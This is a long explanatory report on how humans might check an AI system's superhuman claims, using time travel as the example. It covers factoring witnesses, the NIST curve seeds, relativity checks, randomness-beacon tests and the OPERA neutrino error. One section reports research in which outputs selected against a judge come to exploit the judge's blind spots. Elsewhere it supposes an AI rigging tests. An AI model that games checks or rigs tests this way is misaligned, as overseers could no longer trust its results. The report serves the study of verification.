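# Could humans check an AI's claim to have solved time travel? How to evaluate claims beyond human ability

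## What it takes to check a claim you could not have made yourself

An AI system more capable than any human could announce results that no human could have produced or could fully check. Suppose it claims to have solved time travel. It might present several thousand pages of physics, a plan for a machine, or a single sentence with no supporting material. People would have to decide whether to believe the claim without being able to redo the work.

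The *verification gap* is the difference between what an AI system can produce and what humans can reliably check. Part of the gap comes from speed. Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026) reports a warning from the computer scientist Yaniv Romano that a model can produce a complex result in seconds that may take people months or years to confirm. But a slow check can still be reliable, and for some claims the gap is close to zero, however clever the source.

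Theorists of computation describe this situation using a *prover*, who makes a claim and defends it, and a *verifier*, usually the weaker party, who decides whether to accept it. A check is *complete* if true claims can pass it, and *sound* if false claims almost never do. Either property is easy to get alone, because a verifier can make a check complete by accepting every claim or sound by rejecting every claim.

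### Finding and checking

The obvious way to write 17,947 as a product of two smaller whole numbers is to try dividing it by the primes in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first thirty-one fail. The thirty-second, 131, divides it exactly and gives 137. Someone who is given 131 and 137 can check them with one multiplication: 131 × 100 is 13,100, 131 × 37 is 4,847, and the sum is 17,947.

The pair is a *witness*, a piece of evidence that is hard to find but easy to check. Multiplying the two numbers is a complete check, because the right pair always passes, and a perfectly sound one, because no wrong pair can. Checking only the last digit of the product would still be complete but not sound, because it would accept wrong pairs such as 121 and 147, whose product also ends in 7 but is 17,787.

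With larger numbers, finding the factors becomes far harder than checking them. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a public list of factoring challenges. In September 2026, Stephen Weis factored it with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 30 years. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors in full. Each has 135 digits, and a laptop can multiply them in a fraction of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those is 449,391, and the challenge number ends in 391.

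The P versus NP problem asks, roughly, whether finding a solution is really harder than checking one, or only looks harder because nobody has found a quick method. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes it as the question of "whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve". Most researchers expect the answer to be no, but the problem has been open since 1971. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on the same day that settled an algebraic relative of the problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that researchers had regarded this relative as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s.

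The evidence that checking is easier than solving comes mostly from long experience, and the difference helps only with problems that have a quick check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, excludes unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments from this group, because checking them takes the full competence needed to produce the work. Whether checking is easier in general is also disputed, and that dispute matters most for claims that an AI system is safe.

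### The elliptic-curve seeds

A case from October 2026 shows how much a good witness can help a verifier. In 2000 the US standards institute NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The disputed ones have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated modulo a large prime. Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the worry was about b. As far as anyone knows, nearly every value of b should be safe, but somebody could in principle engineer a weak one. The standard derives b from a 160-bit number called the seed, using a hash, which is a public function that scrambles its input. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some years later it planted a backdoor in a different standard. Perhaps it had tried many seeds until one produced a curve it could break.

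The best available explanation was more innocent. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that Jerry Solinas of the NSA remembered hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the exact words. In 2023, after Solinas's death, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* to whoever could explain five of the published seeds, describing the task as a kind of historical password cracking. Three years later, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that Claude had the answer in under half an hour.

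*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) sets out the answer, which is a recipe and involves no joke. The recipe starts a standard random-number generator, drand48, from the computer's clock. It takes the output one byte at a time, tries each run of 20 bytes as a seed, and discards the seed if the resulting curve fails the standard's tests. With the clock at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, candidate number 1,842 is the seed of the curve P-256. Valsorda wrote an independent implementation of the recipe to verify the claim, and paid the bounty.

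Valsorda did not need to know how Claude found the recipe, because luck cannot explain the match. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and the deepest of the five seeds is candidate number 7,026. Searching every second to that depth yields about 440 billion strings, out of roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. A wrong recipe would therefore have about a 3 in 10³⁷ chance of producing any particular seed, and this recipe produces all five. Even if Claude had tried a million wrong recipes first, a chance match would still be extremely unlikely. The seeds had been in print since 2000, so nobody could have changed them to fit the answer.

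### What a check can rest on

Most claims come without anything so convenient. The table sorts them by the best support a verifier could hope to have.

| The check rests on | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A witness | The factors of RSA-896 | Whether the same method would work on a larger number |
| A formal proof | A theorem written so that a program, a proof assistant, can check every step | Whether the formal theorem is the one in the announcement |
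| An experiment | A device that is supposed to send a signal into the past | Faulty or rigged apparatus, or some other cause for the effect |
| Comparison with known answers | An AI system's results on problems that experts have already solved | Whether its accuracy extends to problems nobody has solved |
| Judgment alone | An assurance that a plan is wise or a machine is safe | Almost everything, if the judge is weaker than the source |

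One announcement can fall into several rows. A claim to have solved time travel might include a derivation that a program could check, a prediction that a laboratory could test, and a promise that using the machine would do no harm, which is a matter of judgment. A verifier has to assess these separately, because a correct derivation is very little evidence that the machine would be harmless.

Witnesses and formal proofs let the verifier separate an untrusted finder from a small trusted checker, an advantage that *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes. A mistake by the finder can make the check fail, but it cannot make a false statement pass.

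### Three questions about any claim

A check can work perfectly and still leave people believing something false. Eigner and colleagues describe one way this happens. They distinguish the claim as the author words it, the artefact that the software runs, and the verdict it returns. A reliable tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but no tool establishes that the artefact matches the claim. For example, a statistical script can return a correct result for a different group of patients from the one the paper names, and the output will not show the mismatch. Asking a second AI system may not help, since two systems that misread the claim in the same way will agree with each other.

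Under their scheme, a checker asks whether the argument is valid and whether it establishes the claim as announced. The scheme leaves out empirical claims, which need testing against data, so for any claim a checker also has to ask whether it is true of the world.

The seed recipe does very well on validity because it produces the published numbers. Anthropic's summary of the finding, "It's just timestamps", matches it well but not completely. The recipe yields roughly twice as many usable seeds as the standard contains, and Valsorda found no convincing reason why half of them never appeared, though a bug may have rejected them.

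Most people wanted to know whether the curves hide a backdoor. Valsorda estimates that an NSA free to choose any second in those two years, and any of the first sixteen suitable candidates, would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. The one specific technique that critics had described needed 70 bits. Cook concludes that the curves "were not seeded with a backdoor", which is slightly stronger than the estimate supports. A billion options are far too few to search for a very rare weakness, but they would be enough to find a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million. The evidence that such a weakness is implausible comes from decades of public cryptanalysis, not from the recipe.

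The three questions would be much more separate for a claim about time travel. A flawless derivation could establish only that some possible universe contains a route into its own past, without showing that a time machine would work in ours.

### Mistakes, and answers selected to pass

Valsorda's check would have worked equally well on an answer from a liar, but many checks would not. A check that wrongly passes one false answer in a thousand works very well when the source makes occasional honest mistakes. It is nearly useless when the source can generate many false answers and keep any that pass, because the chance that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts passes is above 99%. A source that understands how the check works may need only one attempt.

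For this reason theorists define soundness over every possible prover, including those with unlimited computing power, rather than as an average over typical errors. Checking by multiplication meets that standard, because no prover, however intelligent, can make 131 × 138 equal 17,947. A human expert reading a long argument falls far short of it, because the expert has blind spots that a stronger mind may be able to locate better than the expert can.

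In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) give evidence that the danger begins before an AI system sets out to deceive. They set up small programming tasks, each with a hidden target program, and scored candidate programs by the fraction of eight test cases they got right. They also built a shallow judge that never ran the programs and predicted their quality from surface features, such as which instructions appeared and how often. They then drew many random candidates and kept the one that scored best.

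When they picked the winner by running the programs, its true score rose from 0.079 with one candidate to 0.831 with 2,048. When they picked it by the shallow judge's scores, those scores kept rising, but the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104. It fell because a larger search turned up more programs of the kind the judge overrated, even though the programs were random and had no intentions. In a richer set of tasks the true score levelled off instead of falling, so the size of the effect depends on the setting.

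Reddy M and Karmakar also tested language models that judged code written by another model. Instructing a model to win over the judge did not raise the judge's scores, but selecting the judge's favourites from honest attempts produced gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and actual performance. They conclude that a verifier has to be robust under optimization as well as sound and easy to run. Developers commonly use the same kind of selection to train AI systems, generating many answers and reinforcing those that a judge approves. If a physicist finds no error in a time-travel paper from such a system, the paper may be correct, or the training may have favoured papers whose errors physicists miss.

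### Understanding and cost

Even a sound check may leave people with a result they cannot use. *Limits of Truth* (Pesce, 2026) separates verification, which establishes that work meets its stated demand, from discernment, the ability to judge whether the demand was worth making and what the result means. Pesce argues that verification works whatever the difference in intelligence, because a proof checker is a small program that treats every author alike. Discernment, however, fails past each person's "discernment horizon", the point beyond which they can no longer tell whether an answer is right.

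Pesce uses the example of Croesus, the king of Lydia, who tested seven oracles by asking each what he was doing on a certain day. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze cauldron, and Delphi answered correctly. Croesus then asked Delphi whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire, which turned out to be his own. Comparing the oracles' answers with one he already knew was a good test, but it could not help him interpret Delphi's next reply. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) gives another reason to expect this sort of trouble: people are less inclined to check a certified claim than a persuasive one without a certificate.

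Pesce's account has two gaps. He sets hostile systems aside, so the obscure answers he discusses are accurate by definition, but someone checking a real one would not know whether it was accurate. He also treats outcomes mainly as a source's track record, although a well-designed experiment can test a single claim before anyone relies on it, even if no one understands the theory behind it.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share whose results people can afford to verify. If agents can do 60% of tasks more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check 45%, the gap is 15 percentage points. In their model, checking a task costs more when the expert's wage is higher or when it takes longer to find out whether the result was right, and less when the expert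 has more experience. They expect the gap to widen because computing gets cheaper and expert hours do not.

Because the gap is a subtraction, it could be zero even if agents worked entirely on tasks that nobody can afford to check, provided people could check an equal number of tasks that agents cannot do. Catalini and colleagues therefore track the overlap separately, as the "verifiable share". A more basic limit for this report is that they distinguish only between affordable and unaffordable checks. This groups a claim that would take a thirty-year experiment to test with a claim that no experiment could ever test, though a large enough budget would settle only the first.

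## A theory that says time travel is possible

If the AI system delivers a paper but no machine, physicists would know where to begin checking it, because general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, already has solutions that allow time travel. The theory describes gravity as the geometry of spacetime. A formula called the *metric* gives the distance or elapsed time between neighbouring events, and Einstein's equations relate the metric to the matter present.

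The metric also determines which paths light can take from each event. In a diagram these paths form a cone, and anything slower than light must stay inside it. Matter can tilt the cones. If they tilt far enough around a circle, a traveller can stay inside every cone, always moving forward by their own watch, and still return to the event they started from. Physicists call such a path a *closed timelike curve*, and this is what they usually mean by time travel.

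### Gödel's universe

In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel found a solution to Einstein's field equations that describes a rotating universe. Momin, in *The Gödel Solution to the Einstein Field Equations*, explains that a closed timelike curve passes through every point in this universe. The matter in it is ordinary. Zeleny (2013), in *Gödel's Universe*, describes it as a pressureless fluid, combined with a negative cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space.

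Nobody found a mistake in Gödel's mathematics, but Thorne (1992), in *Closed timelike curves*, reports that physicists generally dismissed his solution because it needs a nonzero cosmological constant, or because our universe rotates very little or not at all. The first objection is weaker now, because astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which suggests a nonzero constant. But the constant they infer is positive and Gödel's solution needs a negative one, so it still doesn't describe our universe.

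### A wormhole with a four-year offset

In 1988, Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever proposed something closer to a machine. It uses a wormhole, a short tunnel through spacetime with a mouth at each end. The two mouths start side by side, each with a clock set to zero. One stays at home while the other flies away at 0.8 of the speed of light, turns round after five years and arrives back in year 10. A clock moving at that speed runs at √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times the rate of the one at home, so the clock on the travelling mouth reads 6 years on its return.

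However, the mouths have never moved apart when measured through the tunnel, and their clocks still agree. Someone who enters the returned mouth when its clock reads 6 comes out of the home mouth when the home clock reads 6. They go in during year 10 and come out in year 6, so they can wait four years and watch themselves go in.

The machine cannot take a traveller back to before year 4, however many trips the traveller makes. A flash of light that leaves home in year 4 meets the returning mouth 2.67 light-years away, in year 6.67. The mouth's clock then reads 0.6 × 6.67, which is 4, so the flash comes out at home at the moment it left. A flash sent earlier gets back after it left.

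Stephen Hawking points out in *Chronology protection conjecture* (1992) that bending spacetime in this way would not let anyone travel to a time before the bending started. This weakens his best-known evidence against time machines, the absence of "hordes of tourists from the future". Their absence suggests that nobody built a time machine in our past, but it doesn't rule out one being built next century, because tourists using that machine could not travel back to us.

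### Reading off the matter

Even if the AI system needed great ingenuity to find its metric, working out what matter the metric requires takes almost none. Stoffels (2024) explains in *Positive thinking* that physicists usually choose some matter and solve Einstein's equations for the geometry, which can be very hard. They can instead choose a geometry and compute the matter needed to support it. Almost any geometry gives an answer, so the claim that a spacetime solves Einstein's equations is very weak until someone has examined the matter it requires.

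Le (2026), in *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, sets out the calculation. A program differentiates the metric once to find how directions change from place to place, and again to find the curvature. It then combines the curvature terms into the left-hand side of Einstein's equations and divides by 8π, in suitable units. The result is the *stress-energy tensor*, a table of the energy density, momentum and pressure at each point. *Analyzing Warp Drive Spacetimes with Warp Factory* (2024) presents a toolkit that does this numerically for any metric a user supplies. Both papers are about warp drives, hypothetical bubbles of distorted space that could travel faster than light, but Hawking notes that anyone who could do that could also travel back in time.

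The checker then tests whether the matter satisfies the *energy conditions*, which express the idea that energy should not be negative. The weak energy condition requires every observer moving slower than light to measure an energy density of zero or more. The null energy condition is a similar requirement along rays of light.

The weak condition has to be checked for every observer, because one observer can miss a violation that another measures. Take a material with an energy density of 1 and a pressure of −2 along one axis, in the same units. An observer at rest measures an energy density of 1, but an observer moving along that axis at 0.8 of light speed measures (1 − 2 × 0.64) / 0.36, or about −0.78. In one of the four warp drives that Le tested, checking only one standard observer at each point missed about 73% of the sampled violations of the weak condition in the bubble's wall. Such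 a check is complete but not sound. Earlier software tried about a thousand observers at each point, and Le replaces this sampling with an algebraic test that covers every observer at once.

A person can see without a computer why the wormhole fails the null condition. Rays of light converge as they enter one mouth and spread apart as they leave the other. Ordinary matter attracts light and focuses it, so the tunnel must contain negative energy to push the rays apart. Thorne reports a proof that every wormhole a person could cross needs negative energy, even when the energy is averaged along a ray's whole path.

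Such a failure is serious, but it does not prove that the machine is impossible. Quantum theory allows small amounts of negative energy, such as between two metal plates placed very close together. Stoffels explains that quantum fields can make the energy at a single point as negative as one likes. The average along a complete light ray cannot be negative in flat spacetime, but physicists know of curved spacetimes where it can. Curiel (2014), in *A Primer on Energy Conditions*, argues that nobody clearly understands the status of energy conditions in fundamental physics or when to expect matter to obey them. Passing does not prove that the machine is possible either, because, as Le points out, the calculation does not show that any real material has the required properties.

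### Where the loop comes from

Some recent designs do much better on energy. *Closed Timelike Curves from a Vacuum Traveling Wave* (Xavier, 2026) describes a time machine whose core is empty space, so it contains no matter that could violate the energy conditions. As a wave passes through the core, certain circles in the z direction change from ordinary loops in space into closed timelike curves. The circles exist because Xavier treats z = 0 and z = L as the same place.

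A theorem from November 2026 shows how much depends on that step. If every event can be assigned a number that rises along every path slower than light, no such path can return to the event where it began, just as a walker who only goes uphill cannot get back to the start. Zhang (2026) proves in *A no-go theorem for closed timelike curves in globally null-foliated spacetimes* that a smoothly varying number behaves this way, possibly after its sign is flipped, if the surfaces on which it is constant move at the speed of light everywhere. The number is a witness for the absence of time travel, and it can be checked with one equation.

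In Xavier's metric, z satisfies the equation. If z were an endless line instead of a circle, Zhang's theorem would rule out time travel. The wave determines when the loops become usable, but the loops exist only because z closes into a circle. Zhang finds the same pattern in several older models, including a well-known one by the physicist Amos Ori that Xavier builds on.

The ends could meet because the core is shaped like a ring, as in Ori's model, where such a core sits inside normal space. But then somebody has to show that the new core also fits inside normal space, and Xavier leaves this outside the scope of the work, along with the source of the wave. Xavier still claims in the abstract that the loops develop from "regular, asymptotically flat initial data", meaning a starting state that looks like normal space far away. The metric must also match where the ends join, so the wave must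 have the same height at both. The exponential wave in Xavier's detailed calculations meets that condition only if its height does not vary around the circle.

A patient graduate student could do most of these checks, and a physicist who received an AI system's paper should start here.

### Where checking stops

Hawking's chronology protection conjecture is that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from appearing. As a partial result, he proved that in an infinite universe, creating such curves within a finite region, with nothing coming in from infinity or from a singularity, requires violating the weak energy condition somewhere. Quantum fields can violate that condition, so Hawking looked for a quantum effect that would prevent the curves anyway.

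In the wormhole example, light that leaves home, enters the returning mouth and comes out at home again triples in frequency, because the mouth is approaching at 0.8 of light speed. Around year 4, the light can make the trip repeatedly, tripling in frequency each time. Ordinary light also spreads out on every lap, which can limit its energy. But empty space also has quantum fluctuations, and Hawking argued that their energy would grow without limit as the loop came close to forming, and that the gravity of this energy would distort spacetime and prevent the loop.

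Thorne and his colleague Sung-Won Kim also found that the energy grows, but they expected quantum gravity to cut off the growth in time. For a machine about a metre across, their cutoff leaves a distortion of roughly 1 part in 10³⁵, which no traveller would notice. Hawking thought the cutoff would come much later, when the distortion was already large enough to destroy everything nearby. Although the two sides largely agreed about the growth, their estimates of the distortion differed by some 35 orders of magnitude because no established theory determines where the cutoff belongs. *From wormhole to time machine* (1993) supports Hawking for a set of simple models, in which the distortion becomes large before quantum gravity takes over.

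Hawking admitted that he had no rigorous proof even for his simplest example, and other physicists later found quantum states in which the energy stays finite on the way to the loop. Kay, Radzikowski and Wald (1996), in *Quantum Field Theory on Spacetimes with a Compactly Generated Cauchy Horizon*, studied the boundary beyond which loops can exist, assuming as Hawking did that it arises within a finite region. They proved that, for a simple type of quantum field, the energy at certain points on that boundary is either infinite or has no defined value, even in states where it stays finite everywhere before the boundary.

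Kay and colleagues call their theorem support for Hawking's conjecture and decline to guess what a full quantum theory of gravity would change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Machines* (2004, revised 2024) says the theorem shows that an approximation that treats matter as quantum and spacetime as classical breaks down. Physicists always expected it to break down somewhere. The article concludes that no conclusive theorem against time machines exists.

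The same article, however, discusses Serguei Krasnikov's proof that any spacetime about to develop closed timelike curves also has a possible future without them, obeying the same local laws. So a derivation in which a loop appears after someone switches on a machine does not show that the machine would produce the loop. Some of these loop-free futures have gaps, and physicists have not settled whether a realistic spacetime could have such gaps.

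### What new postulates can establish

To settle whether time travel is possible, an AI system would probably have to supply its own theory of quantum gravity. Software might check every step of the derivation, but the result would still depend heavily on the starting assumptions, as two published theories show. *Closed timelike curves in PT-symmetric wormholes* (2025) postulates a pair of wormholes that reverse a traveller's direction in time, and derives time loops by combining two crossings. *Metric--affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) takes the absence of such loops as a guiding principle and looks for a theory of gravity that fits it. Both derivations could be free of errors, but at most one of the theories could describe our universe.

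A reader should therefore ask for a complete list of the postulates, with the new ones marked, and which of them the time travel depends on. Removing the postulates one at a time often shows which ones matter, as with the circle in Xavier's model. By contrast, *Life on a closed timelike curve* (2024) uses only accepted physics to work out what would happen to objects on such a path. It leaves open whether such paths exist.

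The theory also has to agree with what physicists already know. General relativity correctly predicts that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory explains, and a replacement has to predict the same amount. It also has to reproduce the results of past quantum experiments. A theory that fails these tests is wrong, but passing them is weaker evidence than it seems, because an AI system could search through a vast number of theories and keep those that fit the published data.

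Predictions of unknown results are much harder to select in this way. A useful prediction states a number in advance, differs from what existing theories predict, and concerns something people can measure. The last condition is hard to meet in quantum gravity, whose effects should dominate at energies roughly a million billion times those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. A theory may still have consequences that people can measure. *Metric--affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* suggests that whatever forbids time loops at extreme energies could leave traces in gravity at ordinary energies.

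*Optical time travel* (2026) proposes a laboratory experiment that uses light to imitate the behavior of light near a time machine. According to the paper, the runaway energy in Hawking's argument corresponds to the amplified quantum noise of a laser. The experiment could show whether the amplification works as Hawking described, but not how spacetime would respond, because the light in the experiment has far too little energy to bend spacetime noticeably.

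Suppose the AI system's theory allows the wormhole machine, a rival theory forbids it, and the two predict identical results for every accelerator, telescope and clock that anyone can build. Each successful prediction supports both theories equally, so someone who thought the rival twice as likely at the start should still think so after a thousand successes. They might prefer the theory with fewer postulates, which is a reasonable judgment but doesn't test either theory. They might trust the AI system because it has been right before, but its record comes from questions that people could settle, unlike this one.

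What is feasible can change. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and detectors first registered one in 2015. Until people can test the theory's claim about time travel, that claim remains open, though the theory may well be right about everything people can measure. The remaining disagreement is about what would happen if someone built the machine.

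## A device said to send signals into the past

Suppose the AI system supplies a device that nobody can explain. A message typed into it tomorrow is supposed to come out today. Testers could still check the device, just as Valsorda could check the seed recipe without knowing how Claude had found it. They need a piece of information that nobody has today but that will be public tomorrow.

A *randomness beacon* is a public service that produces such information on a schedule. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes one that posts a new message, called a pulse, every 60 seconds. Each pulse contains 512 random bits, a number, a time stamp, a signature and a hash of the previous pulse. Because of the hash, even the operator cannot change an old pulse unnoticed.

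### Tomorrow's number today

Twenty-four hours ahead, the testers announce which pulse they will use. The device prints 512 bits. The testers lock the printout away and publish only a hash of it. The next day they type the pulse into the device as soon as it appears, and anyone can hash the pulse and compare the result with the published hash.

The printout has to stay secret because a beacon operator who had read it could publish its bits as the pulse, and a worthless device would pass. The operator could also make a working device fail by changing one bit of the pulse.

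The 24 hours also matter because an intruder inside the beacon could read its random bits a minute before the public sees them. According to Blackwell's synopsis of NIST's draft standard, each pulse commits the beacon to the random bits in the next one, so those bits must already exist inside it. A day is 1,440 pulses, much longer than that one minute.

If the bits are random and nobody knows them, the chance of guessing k of them correctly is 2⁻ᵏ. That is 1 in 1,024 for 10 bits and about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴ for all 512, so a full match would almost certainly not be luck.

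### What a match would prove

Luck is only one way for a fake device to pass. Take a tester who starts out thinking that the device has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of being real, and that there is a 10⁻⁶ chance that somebody has compromised the beacon or rigged the test in some other way. (These numbers are only for illustration.) A real device always matches, and so does a successful trick. An honest dud matches with probability 2⁻ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the device is real after a k-bit match are the prior chance of a real device divided by the total chance of every other route to a match:

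odds = 10⁻¹⁵ / (10⁻⁶ + 2⁻ᵏ)

| Bits matched | Chance of matching by luck | Odds that the device is real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 512 | about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The odds stop rising at around 30 matching bits, so the other 482 add nothing. The odds cannot exceed the ratio of the two priors, 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶, however many bits match.

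The match has raised the odds that the device works by a factor of a million, but it has also raised the chance of a trick from one in a million to near certainty. Repeating the test the next day would not help much, because whoever rigged the first run can probably rig the second.

One in a million may also be far too low when the device comes from an AI system more capable than any human. The NIST seeds looked random until Claude found the ordinary generator behind them. If a beacon secretly ran on a similar generator, an AI system could compute tomorrow's pulse today without any new physics. *Trust enhancement by multiple random beacons* describes how a dishonest supplier could make this possible, even with an honest operator, by hiding a tiny pseudorandom generator in the hardware. A dishonest operator could broadcast digits generated long before and leaked to accomplices. A tester who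 puts the chance of a trick at one in a thousand gets a ceiling of 10⁻¹².

### More beacons

*Trust enhancement by multiple random beacons* addresses this by combining beacons in different places under different management. Suppose the device has to predict several beacons on the same day, and each has an independent 10⁻⁶ chance of being compromised. With two beacons, the chance that both are compromised is 10⁻¹², and a full match can raise the odds only to 1,000 to 1 against the device. With three, the chance that all are compromised is 10⁻¹⁸, and a full match gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour.

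It helps if the beacons work in different ways. In 2025 a team led by NIST started a beacon called CURBy, which gets its bits from measurements on pairs of entangled photons. Several organisations jointly certify each step, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST-led Team Uses Quantum Mechanics to Make a Factory For Random Numbers*. Quantum Computing Report gives a success rate of 99.7% over the first 40 days. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) outlines a quantum beacon that would be trustworthy even if its operator were dishonest.

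*Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) notes that the entangled-photon beacon depends on an assumption that its measuring stations cannot communicate during a measurement. The distance between them guarantees this only if nothing travels faster than light, and a device that sends signals into the past might break that rule. But the testers need the guarantee only to calculate how often a fake device would pass, and a fake device gives no reason to doubt the rule.

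The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Somebody who swaps the printout or hacks the computer that compares the hashes defeats every beacon at once. If the chance of that is 10⁻⁹, the odds for the device cannot exceed 10⁻⁶, however many beacons the testers use. An AI system that can break one beacon may also be able to break the others. So the testers also need separate printouts and observers, and even then they have to use judgment to estimate how independent the failures are.

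### Hume on miracles

The philosopher David Hume arrived at the same ceiling in 1748 without using numbers. His rule was that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood "would be more miraculous than the fact which it endeavours to establish". Babbage, in *On Hume's Argument against Miracles* (1838), accepts the rule but rejects Hume's claim that no number of witnesses could satisfy it.

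Babbage imagines witnesses who are right 99 times out of 100. Two independent witnesses will both be wrong in one case out of 10,000, and six will all be wrong in one case out of a trillion. Reasoning from past experience, as Hume did, he puts the odds against a dead man returning to life at 200 billion to 1. All six witnesses being wrong is then five times less likely than the miracle. The beacons take the place of the witnesses, so Babbage's argument applies to them only if they are also independent of each other.

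The philosopher Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), argues that any adequate theory of evidence must allow evidence to establish even a resurrection in principle, while giving little credence to most actual reports of one. He thinks Hume's rule is correct but almost trivial. In a reply, Millican (2013) summarises the complaint: the rule only requires the testimony to make the miracle more likely than not. Even a trivial rule is still useful to a tester if it stops people from collecting more bits when they should be looking for a second beacon.

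### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011, physicists announced a result that, if correct, would have made it possible to send signals into the past. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending a beam of neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, to detectors under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to reach one of those detectors, OPERA, sooner than light could have.

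In relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about the order of two events if light could not have travelled between them in time. So for some observers, a faster-than-light signal arrives before it leaves. If the signals and relay stations moved fast enough, a reply could arrive before anyone had sent the question.

Light takes about 2.44 milliseconds to cover the 730 km. CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011) gives the neutrinos' lead as 60.7 nanoseconds. Light travels about 18 metres in that time. The statistical and systematic uncertainties were 6.9 and 7.4 nanoseconds. Combined, they come to about 10 nanoseconds, so the lead was six times the expected error, or "six sigma". Random errors of that size would produce such a large gap about twice in a billion experiments. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery at five sigma.

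The team knew the distance to within 20 cm and synchronised the two sites with special GPS receivers and atomic clocks, which the Swiss metrology institute had calibrated. But the protons that produced the neutrinos came in bursts lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell which proton had produced which neutrino. The team therefore compared the shape of the proton bursts with the arrival times of more than 15,000 neutrinos and looked for the time shift that made the two fit best.

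CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* includes the original announcement, in which the team asked other physicists to look for mistakes. The statistical fitting was an obvious possible source of error. In October and November, CERN sent bursts only 3 nanoseconds long so that the team could match each neutrino to a burst. Twenty neutrinos again appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the statistical fitting as the cause, but the repeat used the same underground timing equipment.

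*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) explains the fault in its 2012 revision. An optical fibre 8.3 km long carried the GPS time signal down to OPERA's master clock. The team had measured its delay in 2006 and 2007 and kept using that figure. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73.2 nanoseconds longer. A loose connector let less light reach the receiver, so the electronics took longer to register each pulse. The master clock therefore ran 73 nanoseconds behind, and neutrinos that arrived on time got time stamps that were too early.

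A second fault had the opposite effect, making neutrinos look late. The oscillator in the master clock ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, so the clock gained 74 nanoseconds over each 0.6-second cycle before it reset. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos' lead fell to 6.5 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

The team could date the loose connection without neutrinos, using muons from cosmic rays that sometimes passed through OPERA and then LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors should have stayed constant, but it jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the team fixed the connector.

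ICARUS, a third detector in the same laboratory, had also timed neutrinos from the short bursts. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found a lead of 0.3 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of 4.9 and 9.0. They had only seven neutrinos, but these were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000 because ICARUS's time signal came underground along a separately calibrated route, and the fault was in OPERA's route. ICARUS was not completely independent, since it used the GPS link between the sites that CERN and OPERA had set up.

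ICARUS had already provided a different kind of evidence. The physicists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued that neutrinos moving faster than light should lose energy, partly by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. ICARUS looked for such pairs and found none. Antonello and colleagues say this limits any excess over light speed to 2.5 parts in 100 million, about a thousandth of what OPERA had reported. That limit depends on Cohen and Glashow's theory being right, but a checker who cannot repeat a measurement can often test one of its consequences in this way.

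In June 2012, four experiments at Gran Sasso reported neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light. CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said the result was "what we all expected deep down".

The six-sigma figure measured the chance of a fluke, assuming that the team had listed every source of error and estimated each one correctly, so it was not evidence against a loose cable. A physicist who gave an unnoticed timing fault of this size a one-in-a-thousand chance, and faster-than-light neutrinos one in a million, should have favoured the fault by 1,000 to 1, and a higher sigma would not have changed those odds.

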